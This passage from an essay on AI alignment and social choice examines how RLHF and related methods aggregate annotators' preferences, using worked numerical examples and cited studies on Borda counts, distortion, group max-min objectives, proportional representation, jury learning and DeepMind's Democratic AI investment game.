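A planner can weight people's utilities, as Rosenfeld and Xu propose, only if she knows them. Standard RLHF has only pooled choices, which leave out effort and family background. A welfarist wants those left out, but also wants the result to depend on how well off people are. Pooled choices can get that wrong even when every annotator behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

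Suppose 60 of 100 annotators would each gain 2 units of utility if a chatbot gave response A instead of response B, and the other 40 would each gain 4 units if it gave B instead of A. Total utility favours B, by 160 to 120.

| | Gain from A rather than B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Each of the 40 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Average of all 100 | −0.4 | 53.6% |

In the pooled file, annotators choose A in about 54% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.14 higher than B. The developer therefore trains the chatbot to give the response that does less good. If she knew which type each annotator belonged to, she could apply the formula to each type separately. One type chooses A 88.1% of the time, which implies a gap of 2 in favour of A, and the other chooses it 1.8% of the time, which implies a gap of 4 in favour of B. The average gap is 0.4 in favour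 of B, so B would score higher.

Pooling fails here because choice rates can't go above 100%. A gain of 2 already moves someone's choice rate 38 percentage points from an even split, and a gain of 4 moves it only 48 points, so the 40 annotators' choices reflect little of the fact that they have twice as much at stake. If the gains were 0.2 and 0.4 instead, people would choose A 49% of the time and the pooled score would correctly favour B, because the curve relating gains to choice rates is almost straight near an even split.

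How much people differ therefore affects the pooled score. If all 100 annotators had the average gain of −0.4, they would choose A only 40% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues credit Shirali and colleagues (2025) with showing that pooled RLHF differs from averaging individual choice probabilities by a variance term, which depends on how widely preferences are spread. They also list that work among recent calls to collect preferences by group or individual.

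### What a pooled fit computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two responses, the pooled scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here uses the average share of comparisons each response wins. The result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

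The best-fitting scores predict exactly as many wins for each response as it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with more wins must have the higher score.

Now suppose there is also a response C and, for simplicity, that people always answer consistently. The 60 annotators rank A first, B second and C last, while the 40 rank B first, C second and A last.

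| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B comes first. If the 40 annotators moved C to the bottom, A would win all its comparisons with C, its average would rise to 80%, and it would overtake B. Yet nobody would feel differently about A or B. The pooled fit therefore violates binary independence, so it isn't welfarist in the formal sense, although it uses no facts about anyone.

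C helps in the first case because it gives a rough sign of how strong the preferences are. The 40 annotators ranked C between B and A, which suggests that A is a good deal worse for them than B. But this sign depends on which responses the developer happened to include.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe Borda as replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all that person's utilities. A response that would change one person's life can therefore get the same top score as a response that another person only slightly prefers to the rest.

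Their own example concerns a person's circumstances. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else. Suppose a paragraph about the grant costs 80 of 100 students 1 unit of benefit each, and gives the other 20 students 50 units each because they learn how to pay for college. Including the paragraph gains 1,000 units and loses 80, but the pooled data favour leaving it out because most students prefer that.

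The pooled ranking matches average utility under some conditions, such as when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent from one response to the next. The grant breaks this condition because it matters a great deal to a few students, which isn't true of most responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the opposite mistake, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

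### Choosing a different voting rule

A developer who dislikes the Borda count can change the loss function, which measures how badly the scores fit the recorded choices. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses designed to implement two other rules, Copeland's and Kemeny's. Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, while Kemeny's picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest recorded comparisons.

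The usual loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. The "Soft Kemeny" loss levels off, so one comparison can't cost much more than another. If Δ is the score of the first response minus that of the second, and y is 1 when the annotator chose the first and −1 when she chose the second, the loss is

1 / (1 + e^(yΔ/τ))

As τ shrinks, this approaches 1 for each comparison the ranking gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. The "Soft Copeland" loss also levels off, but includes a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. Apart from that penalty, its sharpest form also just counts wrong comparisons, so it seems closer to Kemeny's rule than its name suggests.

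An and colleagues tested the loss functions on invented preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives. When they mixed groups with different preferences, the Bradley-Terry fit often failed to choose an alternative that beat each of the others in a majority vote, but Soft Kemeny always chose it. They didn't train a language model or use real annotators.

None of this helps the 40 annotators. With only A and B available, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all choose A, because it wins most of the comparisons. When C is added in the position that helped B, Copeland and Kemeny still choose A, but Borda chooses B. A welfarist would see that as a reason to prefer Borda. These losses let a developer choose how to count votes, but the votes still don't show how much anyone stands to gain.

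### When everyone prefers the response with the lower score

The Borda count respects unanimity, but a real reward model may not, because it has to generalise from features of the text and so can't give each response an arbitrary score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this for models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a broad class of other convex losses, can violate weak Pareto by ranking a response above one that every annotator prefers to it.

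A simplified version of their construction uses two features, detail and warmth. The 60 annotators value both equally. The other 40 dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Utility for the 60 | Utility for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the developer has comparisons of A, B and C only, and each annotator always chooses the response with the higher utility. The two groups rank the three responses in opposite orders, so B wins half its comparisons, and the best fit puts its score halfway between the other two. Detail falls in equal steps from A to B to C, but warmth doesn't, so the model bases its scores entirely on detail. It then scores D below C, although all 100 annotators prefer D to C. Ge and colleagues show, by adding near-copies of the responses to the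 training data, that this failure can occur even when the developer has comparisons of the two misranked responses.

Kaplow and Shavell used weak Pareto to argue against giving weight to effort. Here a method that uses no information about effort violates the same principle. Information about the annotators would prevent the violation in this example. If the developer estimated each group's weights separately and averaged them by group size, the weights would be 0.2 for detail and 0.6 for warmth, so D would score 0.1 and C would score 0.

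It is less clear how far this applies to real systems, because developers often train the whole network, not just the weights on fixed features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the problem can still occur with more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks whose parameters have suitable limits. The paper also shows that, for linear models and under further assumptions, the usual training restores unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the responses in each pair are equally far apart. Such a dataset is idealised, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing which pairs to show people.

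Ge and colleagues prove that the linear fit can also violate majority consistency, which requires the scores to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some ranking does so and the model can represent that ranking. They propose a rule that satisfies both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model. For a welfarist, violating majority consistency is less serious than ranking C above D, which no sum of utilities could do. In the opening example, the majority prefers A even though B has the higher sum of utilities.

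### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method delivers. The worst case of this ratio is the method's distortion. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each gap in utility multiplied by the same number β for everyone. The opening example fits this set-up with β = 4 if the 60 get 0.5 from A and 0 from B, while the 40 get 1 from B and 0 from A. Average utility is then 0.3 with A and 0.4 with B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.33.

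If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. As β rises, people choose more consistently, and their choices show which response they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In another population, all 100 people might gain 0.14 from A, on the scale of the opening table. They would also choose A about 54% of the time, so the developer would get the same file, but here A is better. A method that uses only the file must give the same answer for both populations. If the developer had many answers from one person to each comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula would recover that person's utility gaps.

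Some methods come closer to the limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head choices. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β, which is twice that guarantee when β is large, even without a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are worst cases, and the distortion on a typical dataset may be much smaller. In the opening example, Nash learning does no better than RLHF, because with two responses it also gives everyone A.

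A system that knows something about its users can do better by giving different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, learn one policy that meets the optimal guarantee for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give it every time, that group's distortion approaches 1. The worst case does not improve if group membership doesn't predict people's preferences.

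A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The approach suits coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's, but a hospital can't give a kidney to a different patient for each annotator.

### A model that answers like a randomly chosen annotator

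Wojtowicz and colleagues study decisions that the model makes once for everyone. In their set-up, the model chooses between two responses at random, with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply, rather than always giving the higher-scoring one. They show that if questions come in the same proportions in training and in use, a pooled model then has the same average effect on each person as picking a random annotator for each question and copying that annotator's choice.

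They measure a person's welfare relative to a model that chooses by tossing a fair coin. If p is the chance that the model gives A, each of the 60 annotators gets 2(p − ½) and each of the 40 gets −4(p − ½), so the total is −40(p − ½).

| | Chance of A | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 53.6% | 0.07 | −0.14 | −1.4 |
| Highest total | 0% | −1 | 2 | 20 |
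| Nobody loses more than 0.5 | 25% | −0.5 | 1 | 10 |

With many questions, a list of numbers called the model's "impact" replaces p. For each question, the researchers multiply the difference between the two responses' features by the model's chance of choosing the first response minus ½, then average the results over all questions. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, their welfare is the sum of the impact's numbers with the same weights. The impacts a model can have form a convex solid with flat sides, so finding the best one is a standard problem in linear optimisation. A limit on how much anyone can lose cuts off part of the solid. This has the same effect as giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise lose too much, so the limit treats people differently because of their welfare, not because of who they are.

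If a model answers like a random annotator and people's choices are perfectly consistent, nobody can gain by lying, because an annotator's answer matters only when the model copies it. Under the Borda count, people have an incentive to lie, for example by ranking their favourite's closest rival last. But when the model answers like a random annotator, a small group with a great deal to lose has no more influence than its numbers give it, so the loss can be arbitrarily bad as a fraction of the best achievable total.

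The four datasets in the paper were less extreme. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength, so imitating a random annotator lost a limited share of the best possible total. People disagreed more about trolley problems and chatbot responses. Among 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses, pooled RLHF left some worse off than a coin toss would have, and so did the utilitarian optimum. Limits on losses protected them but lowered the average, mainly because a few people's limits were hard to meet.

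The researchers estimated each person's utilities from that person's own choices. On choices held back for testing, the estimates predicted 88% of those about kidneys but only 60% of those in the trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%. The finding that particular people would lose is therefore less certain than the mathematics.

### Ignoring attributes in the ranking, and ignoring them in the data

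A file without names can still give some people more say than others, as with Mira's 70 comparisons. It may also prevent a developer from producing the anonymous ranking that a welfarist wants. In the opening example, the developer can count each person's utility equally only if they can tell the 60 annotators from the 40.

A student's circumstances, here their income, are evidence of how much they would gain from the paragraph on the Pell Grant, just as Paul's month was evidence of how much another $200 would help him. A developer who deletes incomes, believing they shouldn't affect the ranking, ends up favouring the richer students.

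Telling annotators apart doesn't require knowing who they are. A random code linking each person's answers would make it possible to estimate that person's preferences, if they answered enough questions. Without such a link, even knowing exactly how annotators split on every pair of options can leave out a great deal. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in arguing for giving each group's favourite a share of the outcomes. Suppose half the annotators rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison is a tie. The same is true if half rank B above A above C and the rest reverse that, but B is then the favourite of half the annotators instead of none.

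Sometimes a developer can at least detect that people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with no labels to show which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging each response by the bottom of its range cut this to 13% in one version, while accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The range can show a developer that people disagree, but not who would gain more, so it couldn't settle the choice between A and B.

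### Does a consistent choice mean a strong preference?

In the opening example, B won once the developer knew the types, because she used the consistency of each person's choices to infer the size of their gain. This assumes that equal gains make people equally consistent. The theorems of Gölz and colleagues and of Brodkey and colleagues rely on the same assumption, since both use one β for the whole population.

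Without assuming that all annotators share the same β, the developer can infer only β multiplied by the gain from their choices. The 40 annotators who choose B 98% of the time may gain 4 each with a β of 1, or 1 each with a β of 4. The sum favours B by 160 to 120 in the first case, but A by 120 to 40 in the second, so the developer still can't tell which response is better, even knowing who made each choice. Assuming a shared β reintroduces the comparisons between people that Arrow ruled out.

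Consistency probably does not measure how much is at stake. Almost everyone would always choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, though the correction would improve hardly anyone's life. Someone choosing between two treatments for a serious illness may waver because the decision is hard, even though a great deal depends on it.

Consistency also depends on the annotator's effort and circumstances. Someone who reads each response carefully will choose more consistently than someone who is tired or working in a second language, and the model will then treat the careful reader as having more to gain. So effort and circumstance can influence the ranking even if the developer believes she has put in only utilities. Similarly, where people were found to differ mainly in how strongly they feel about kidneys, some of the difference may be in attention.

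A developer could ask people directly how much a response matters to them, or let them rate responses, as the coffee drinkers did. But two people who care equally may give different numbers, such as 9 and 6. Rescaling each person's answers to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because with only two responses it makes everyone's gain from getting their preferred one equal to 1, and the majority gets A again.

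## Weighting people by group, stake or expertise

A developer who knows which annotator gave which answer can give some people's answers more weight. Most voting rules satisfy standard anonymity, which forbids this. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI developers should follow the same norm. Some annotators have more experience than others. Some also take their opinions from each other, so ten matching answers may amount to one independent view.

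### Raising the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. Their method fits a reward model r_u for each group u and trains one language model π to achieve

max over π of [ min over u of E(r_u) − β × drift from the original model ]

At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour. Annotators needn't say which group they belong to, because the method assigns each of them to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

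With two groups of equal size, a single pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained versions of the language model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Judged by the minority's preferences, the version trained on ten-to-one pooled feedback won 45% of comparisons and the max-min version won 60%. Judged by the majority's preferences, they won 55% and 57.5%.

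The minority's gain is large, but both groups did better than with the original model, so their wishes can't have conflicted much. In a smaller test, 80% of annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a short positive review satisfies everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the smaller and more distinctive a group is, the worse a single reward model serves it, which they call an impossibility result. But if groups want incompatible things, any single model, including one trained by their method, will fall short of somebody's ideal.

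Like the worst-off rule, the objective needs scores whose levels can be compared across groups, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't supply. If 10 is added to all of one group's scores, they fit the choices equally well, but that group would then probably never count as the worst served. The developer has to choose a zero point for each group, perhaps the score of the original model's answers. *MPO* (2025) says that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models is expensive.

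### Two options for three people

Even when utilities are comparable, the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. Here persons 1 and 2 belong to group A, and person 3 is the only member of group B.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average of A | Average of B | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option p | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Option q | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

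Each option gives two people 4 and one person 1, so every anonymous welfarist rule ranks the options equally. Max-min over group averages ranks q higher, because the lowest group average is 2.5 under q and 1 under the other option.

If persons 1 and 3 swap utilities but stay in their groups, p becomes (1, 4, 4) and q becomes (4, 4, 1), so the method now ranks p above q. It therefore fails standard anonymity. If they swap groups as well, A consists of persons 2 and 3, whose average is still 4 in p and 2.5 in q. The method still ranks q above p, as joint anonymity requires.

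Like the rule that favours the worker, the method satisfies Pareto indifference and escapes the welfarism theorem only because each person's attribute, here their group, is the same in every option. Suppose a new option r gives everyone the same utility as p, but persons 1 and 3 have swapped groups. The group averages in r are 2.5 for A and 4 for B, so the method ranks r above p although each person is equally well off in both. A developer may never face such a choice between age groups, because a chatbot can't change anyone's age, but the choice can arise between districts, because a housing policy can change who lives in each one.

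Person 1 can object that q leaves them exactly as badly off as p would leave person 3. The method still chooses q because person 2, who belongs to the same group as person 1, is doing well. That is a poor reason if persons 1 and 2 are strangers. It is a better reason if they share their income, or if people like person 3 have lost every previous decision and the table omits those losses.

Redrawing the groups can also reverse the result, so whoever draws them can decide which option wins. If person 1 is alone and persons 2 and 3 are together, p wins by 2.5 to 1. If each person is a separate group, the options tie.

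Learning the groups from people's choices removes some of that power. If two annotators swap all their answers, they also swap groups, so the method can satisfy standard anonymity. But it then violates binary independence. If person 1's answers about other options came to resemble person 3's, the method might group them together, and p and q would tie even though nobody had changed their mind about p or q.

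### Giving each group's favourite a share

Kim and colleagues protect minorities without giving anyone's answers extra weight. They count people with the same favourite response as a group, and want the model to give that response about as often as the group's share of the population. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal these shares, but they do set upper limits. Everyone whose favourite is A chooses A in every comparison, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate against any other response. If u_i is that lowest win rate for response i, the model gives response i with probability

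π_i = u_i / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

where M is the number of responses. In the earlier example, 60 annotators ranked A, B, C and 40 ranked B, C, A. The lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0 for C, so the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the groups exactly. When the limits add up to more than 1, each favourite still gets at least its group's share divided by their total.

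Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, against 60% for the proportional method. But RLHF gave some groups' favourites no chance of being chosen, while the proportional method gave even the worst-served group's favourite 49% of its fair share.

In tests with language models where people had different favourite colours, the proportional method won 62% of comparisons with the original model, while direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF, won 86%. When people preferred different styles of answer, the win rates were almost equal, at 84% and 85%, and the proportional method gave the worst-served group 50% of its fair share instead of 38%. Those shares are less certain because an AI system classified the styles.

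The method satisfies standard anonymity because it depends only on how many people chose each response. But it gives weight to a person's favourite response even when everyone else finds it terrible. If 5% of annotators like a defamatory answer best and the rest rank it last, the model may give that answer up to 5% of the time.

### Choosing whose judgement decides

A platform that moderates comments usually needs one decision for everyone. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace annotators' conflicting answers with the majority's before training, which discards the minority's view. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the developer choose whose views decide. The developer allocates twelve jury seats, say six to women and six to men, and a model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a comment. The system draws 100 juries that fit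 this allocation, averages the predictions within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

If 10 of 100 annotators belong to a group that gets half the seats, each member is nine times as likely to serve as anyone outside the group. This allocation, like giving doctors a second vote, violates standard anonymity but can satisfy joint anonymity.

Five people rated each of the dataset's 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Using annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from accounting for differences between members of the same group, which is a reason not to treat a few jurors as speaking for everyone in their groups.

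Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries for a hypothetical platform, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of the juries. Compared with the original annotators, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, they reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, especially on comments that annotators disagreed about.

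This shows that the decisions changed, but not that they got better. Some of the changes may come from the new model instead of the new juries. Gordon and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't compare the moderators' juries with the original mix of annotators run through the same model. They acknowledge that a developer could choose racist jurors or blame a jury for the company's own policy, and they recommend publishing each jury's composition.

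### Knowledge and stake

The moderators gave different reasons for giving a group more say. Seven mentioned its experience or knowledge of the issue, six mentioned its history of marginalisation, and four said that the comments targeted it.

Knowledge is the easiest of these to turn into a weight, at least for questions of fact. Conitzer and colleagues mention a weighted majority rule from Nitzan and Paroush. If someone is right with probability p and people's errors are independent, the best weight is log(p / (1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. If the five all read the same website, their errors aren't independent and they should get less combined weight.

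The formula doesn't apply to every question an expert might answer. A doctor may know better than a patient how likely a treatment is to work, but not how much pain an extra month of life is worth. A record of accuracy on the first question doesn't justify giving the doctor extra weight on the second.

Whether to weight people by stake depends on what the developer has already measured. In the earlier example, 60 annotators would each gain 2 from response A, and 40 would each gain 4 from B. If the developer has only their votes, doubling the weight of the 40 changes the result from 60–40 for A to 80–60 for B, the response with the higher total utility. If she has the utilities, doubling those of the 40 counts their stake twice and increases B's lead from 160–120 to 320–120. A welfarist can therefore support extra weight for people affected by a decision when it makes up for missing utilities,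 and reject it when the utilities are known.

Conitzer and colleagues start from the ideal of counting the preferences of everyone a system will affect. They suggest that a developer who can't ask everyone could draw a representative sample, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them.

### Repairing a sample, or ranking people

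Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women, but only 20 of its 100 annotators are. Dividing each group's share of users by its share of annotators gives women a weight of 50/20 = 2.5 and men a weight of 50/80 = 0.625. Each woman's answer then counts four times as much as a man's, but only to correct for the shortage of women in the sample. If every user answered, all the weights would be 1.

Some weights make up for missing information. The doctor's extra weight would disappear if everyone knew the facts, and a weight for stake would disappear if the developer could measure utilities. Even with better data, though, max-min over groups would still rank q above p. That ranking rests on a judgement about whose losses matter more, and person 1 can demand a justification that the data wouldn't provide.

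The moderators' juries are harder to classify. About 74% of the original annotators were White, while roughly three quarters of the moderators' jurors were non-White. This change would make the sample representative if the platform's users had a similar racial makeup, but the platform had no users. Without that match, one of the moderators' other reasons would have to justify the weights.

Conitzer and colleagues propose a way to repair a sample and still count everyone equally. A model ψ predicts how a person with features f would rate response y to prompt x. The developer makes a list of N sets of features that matches the affected population, and scores each response by

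W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

Here W could be the plain average. The attributes help to predict what people want, and W can ignore them. But if the predictions are less accurate for a minority, a perfectly representative list will still misrepresent that minority.

Weights also give people a reason to lie about who they are. An annotator can claim to belong to a group with reserved seats or, if the method learns groups from answers, give unusual answers to get a group of their own. In the three-person example, person 1 could turn a loss into a tie that way. Even without weights, people can exaggerate their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6.

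Kim and colleagues' method limits this kind of gain without detecting lies. A group with 20% of the population can't push its favourite above 60%, whatever it reports. This limit would still let the group triple its influence, but in the film test the average gain from lying was less than 0.001 under one version of the method, compared with 0.06 under RLHF.

### Whom developers have asked

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and thank external reviewers for their feedback. Willison (2026) counts fifteen outside contributors, including a pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and a bishop with a background in moral theology. Inviting people with such backgrounds looks like weighting by expertise, with a weight of zero for everyone not invited.

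In an earlier exercise, Anthropic trained one small model on a constitution drawn from public input and another on a constitution the company wrote itself. One of the public's statements put the common good ahead of individual rights, while another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and the participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Staff and a reasoning model turned disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

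OpenAI doesn't describe weighting participants by country, group or expertise. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. To represent the world, each US participant's answers would need about a twelfth of the weight given to each other participant's. If the aim were to represent OpenAI's users instead, the weights would depend on where those users live.

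These weights might have made little difference to the changes OpenAI adopted, because it focused on preferences that participants shared. It left their disagreements, where the choice of weights matters most, to future research.

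## Preferences that are themselves about effort and circumstance

A developer can count everyone's answers equally and still build a system that rewards effort, because that may be what people ask for. The clearest evidence that they do comes from experiments in which spectators divide earnings between two workers. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* describes a spectator's fairness ideal as a rule for how much to transfer between the workers, given how much their earnings depended on luck. Economists usually distinguish three ideals. Suppose one worker has $6 and the other has nothing.

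| Spectator | Transfer if the better worker won | Transfer if a coin toss picked the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $3 | $3 |
| Libertarian | $0 | $0 |
| Meritocrat | $0 | $3 |

Only the meritocrat's choice depends on who did better. Incentives can't explain that choice, since the work is over. Utility can't explain it either if the money would do each worker as much good in both cases, because a welfarist spectator would then have to make the same transfer both times.

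Suppose 100 spectators vote on whether to split the money equally or leave it alone, and 40 are meritocrats, 30 egalitarians and 30 libertarians. After a coin toss, 70 vote to split it, while after a performance contest, 70 vote to leave it alone. The majority vote matches the meritocrats' policy in both cases, although most voters are not meritocrats.

The mix of ideals varies between countries. The economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden gave Americans and Norwegians the same choices. In both countries, people accepted more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck, but Norwegians were more often egalitarian and Americans more often libertarian. Both countries are rich, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. But the difference matters for a system that learns from votes. If 55 of the 100 spectators were egalitarians, the majority would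 split the money in both cases, so the two workers' pay would depend on whom the developer had asked.

### A game in which an AI system learned to divide money

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to find a way of sharing money that people would vote for (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Groups of four played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, which was 10 or fewer. The experimenters assigned these endowments at random. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" then paid it out.

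The researchers compared the system with three fixed rules. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while each of the others has 2 and contributes both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

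With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so everyone is tempted to give nothing, and contributions fell over time. Paying by coins contributed removes that temptation but keeps the rich player ahead. Paying by share of endowment treats the endowment as a circumstance and the fraction given as effort, much as Roemer's rule compares people only with others who started alike. But the rich player in the example then gets back half of what he put in. In the experiment, the rich player's contributions stayed flat under this rule, which left less to share.

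To train the system, the researchers first built simulated players, neural networks that imitated how earlier participants had played. A simulated player divided its total payout under each of two referees by its endowment, and was more likely to vote for the referee with the higher result. The system then adjusted how it divided the fund to win as many simulated votes as possible.

Finally, real people played ten rounds under the learned mechanism and ten under a rival mechanism, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

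| Rival rule | Votes for the learned mechanism | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| By coins contributed | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| By share of endowment contributed | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

(In an earlier version of the paper, the counts for the last rival add up to 1,768 votes, which would make its figure 53.8%.)

The mechanism roughly followed the third rule, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment. It applied the same formula whichever seat a player occupied, so it satisfied joint anonymity.

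### Desert, or a good incentive?

A player who cared only about money could have cast the same votes as one who believed in desert with an allowance for unequal starts. Threatening to withhold payouts makes others contribute, and a bigger fund can leave everyone richer. Koster and colleagues asked the players afterwards which referee would be fairer and which would be better for them personally. Both answers predicted votes, but the answer about personal gain predicted them far better, and the researchers describe the voting as mostly, though not exclusively, self-interested.

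The simulated voters had no views on fairness, but each divided its payouts by its endowment, which favoured the poor. An extra coin influenced the vote of a player with 2 coins as much as five extra coins influenced the vote of a player with 10. When a vote was close, the system could gain about five times as much support by giving a coin to a poor player than to a rich one. The researchers chose this formula because it had best predicted real votes in pilot games. A welfarist could explain it by saying that a coin matters more to someone who has few.

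The votes also varied with the endowments. When everyone had 10 coins, the second and third rules were identical, since equal contributions were also equal shares of an endowment. The learned mechanism still beat the third rule with 64.5% of the votes, a lead that concern about unequal starts can't explain. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it got 162 of 372 votes (43.5%). The third rule corrects most directly for circumstance, and the learned mechanism did best against it when endowments were equal.

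The researchers trained a second system on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own return, instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. With little incentive to contribute, the rich player soon stopped, which made the poorer players worse off too, and 421 of 736 participants preferred the original mechanism. The researchers also gave 61 former players about an hour's training, then had them divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of the players, 62.4% preferred the original mechanism to these human referees, whose payouts responded less to what people had contributed.

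A cleaner test of desert would let spectators, rather than players, divide the fund after the last round, when no payout could affect anyone's contribution.

Later work has mostly improved the method. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design* that the original approach was circular. Finding a good mechanism requires good simulations of people, but building those simulations requires data on how people behave under that mechanism. One successor, HCMD-zero, starts with a random way of dividing the money, collects votes, trains a better mechanism on simulated voters, and tests it on new people. After about seven rounds, its mechanism was more popular than strong rivals designed by people. Tacchetti and colleagues still describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They warn that majority voting can disenfranchise minorities. This danger was easy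 to miss in the investment game, where the majority was also the disadvantaged group. They also warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the system may try to manipulate it.

### Drinking and kidneys

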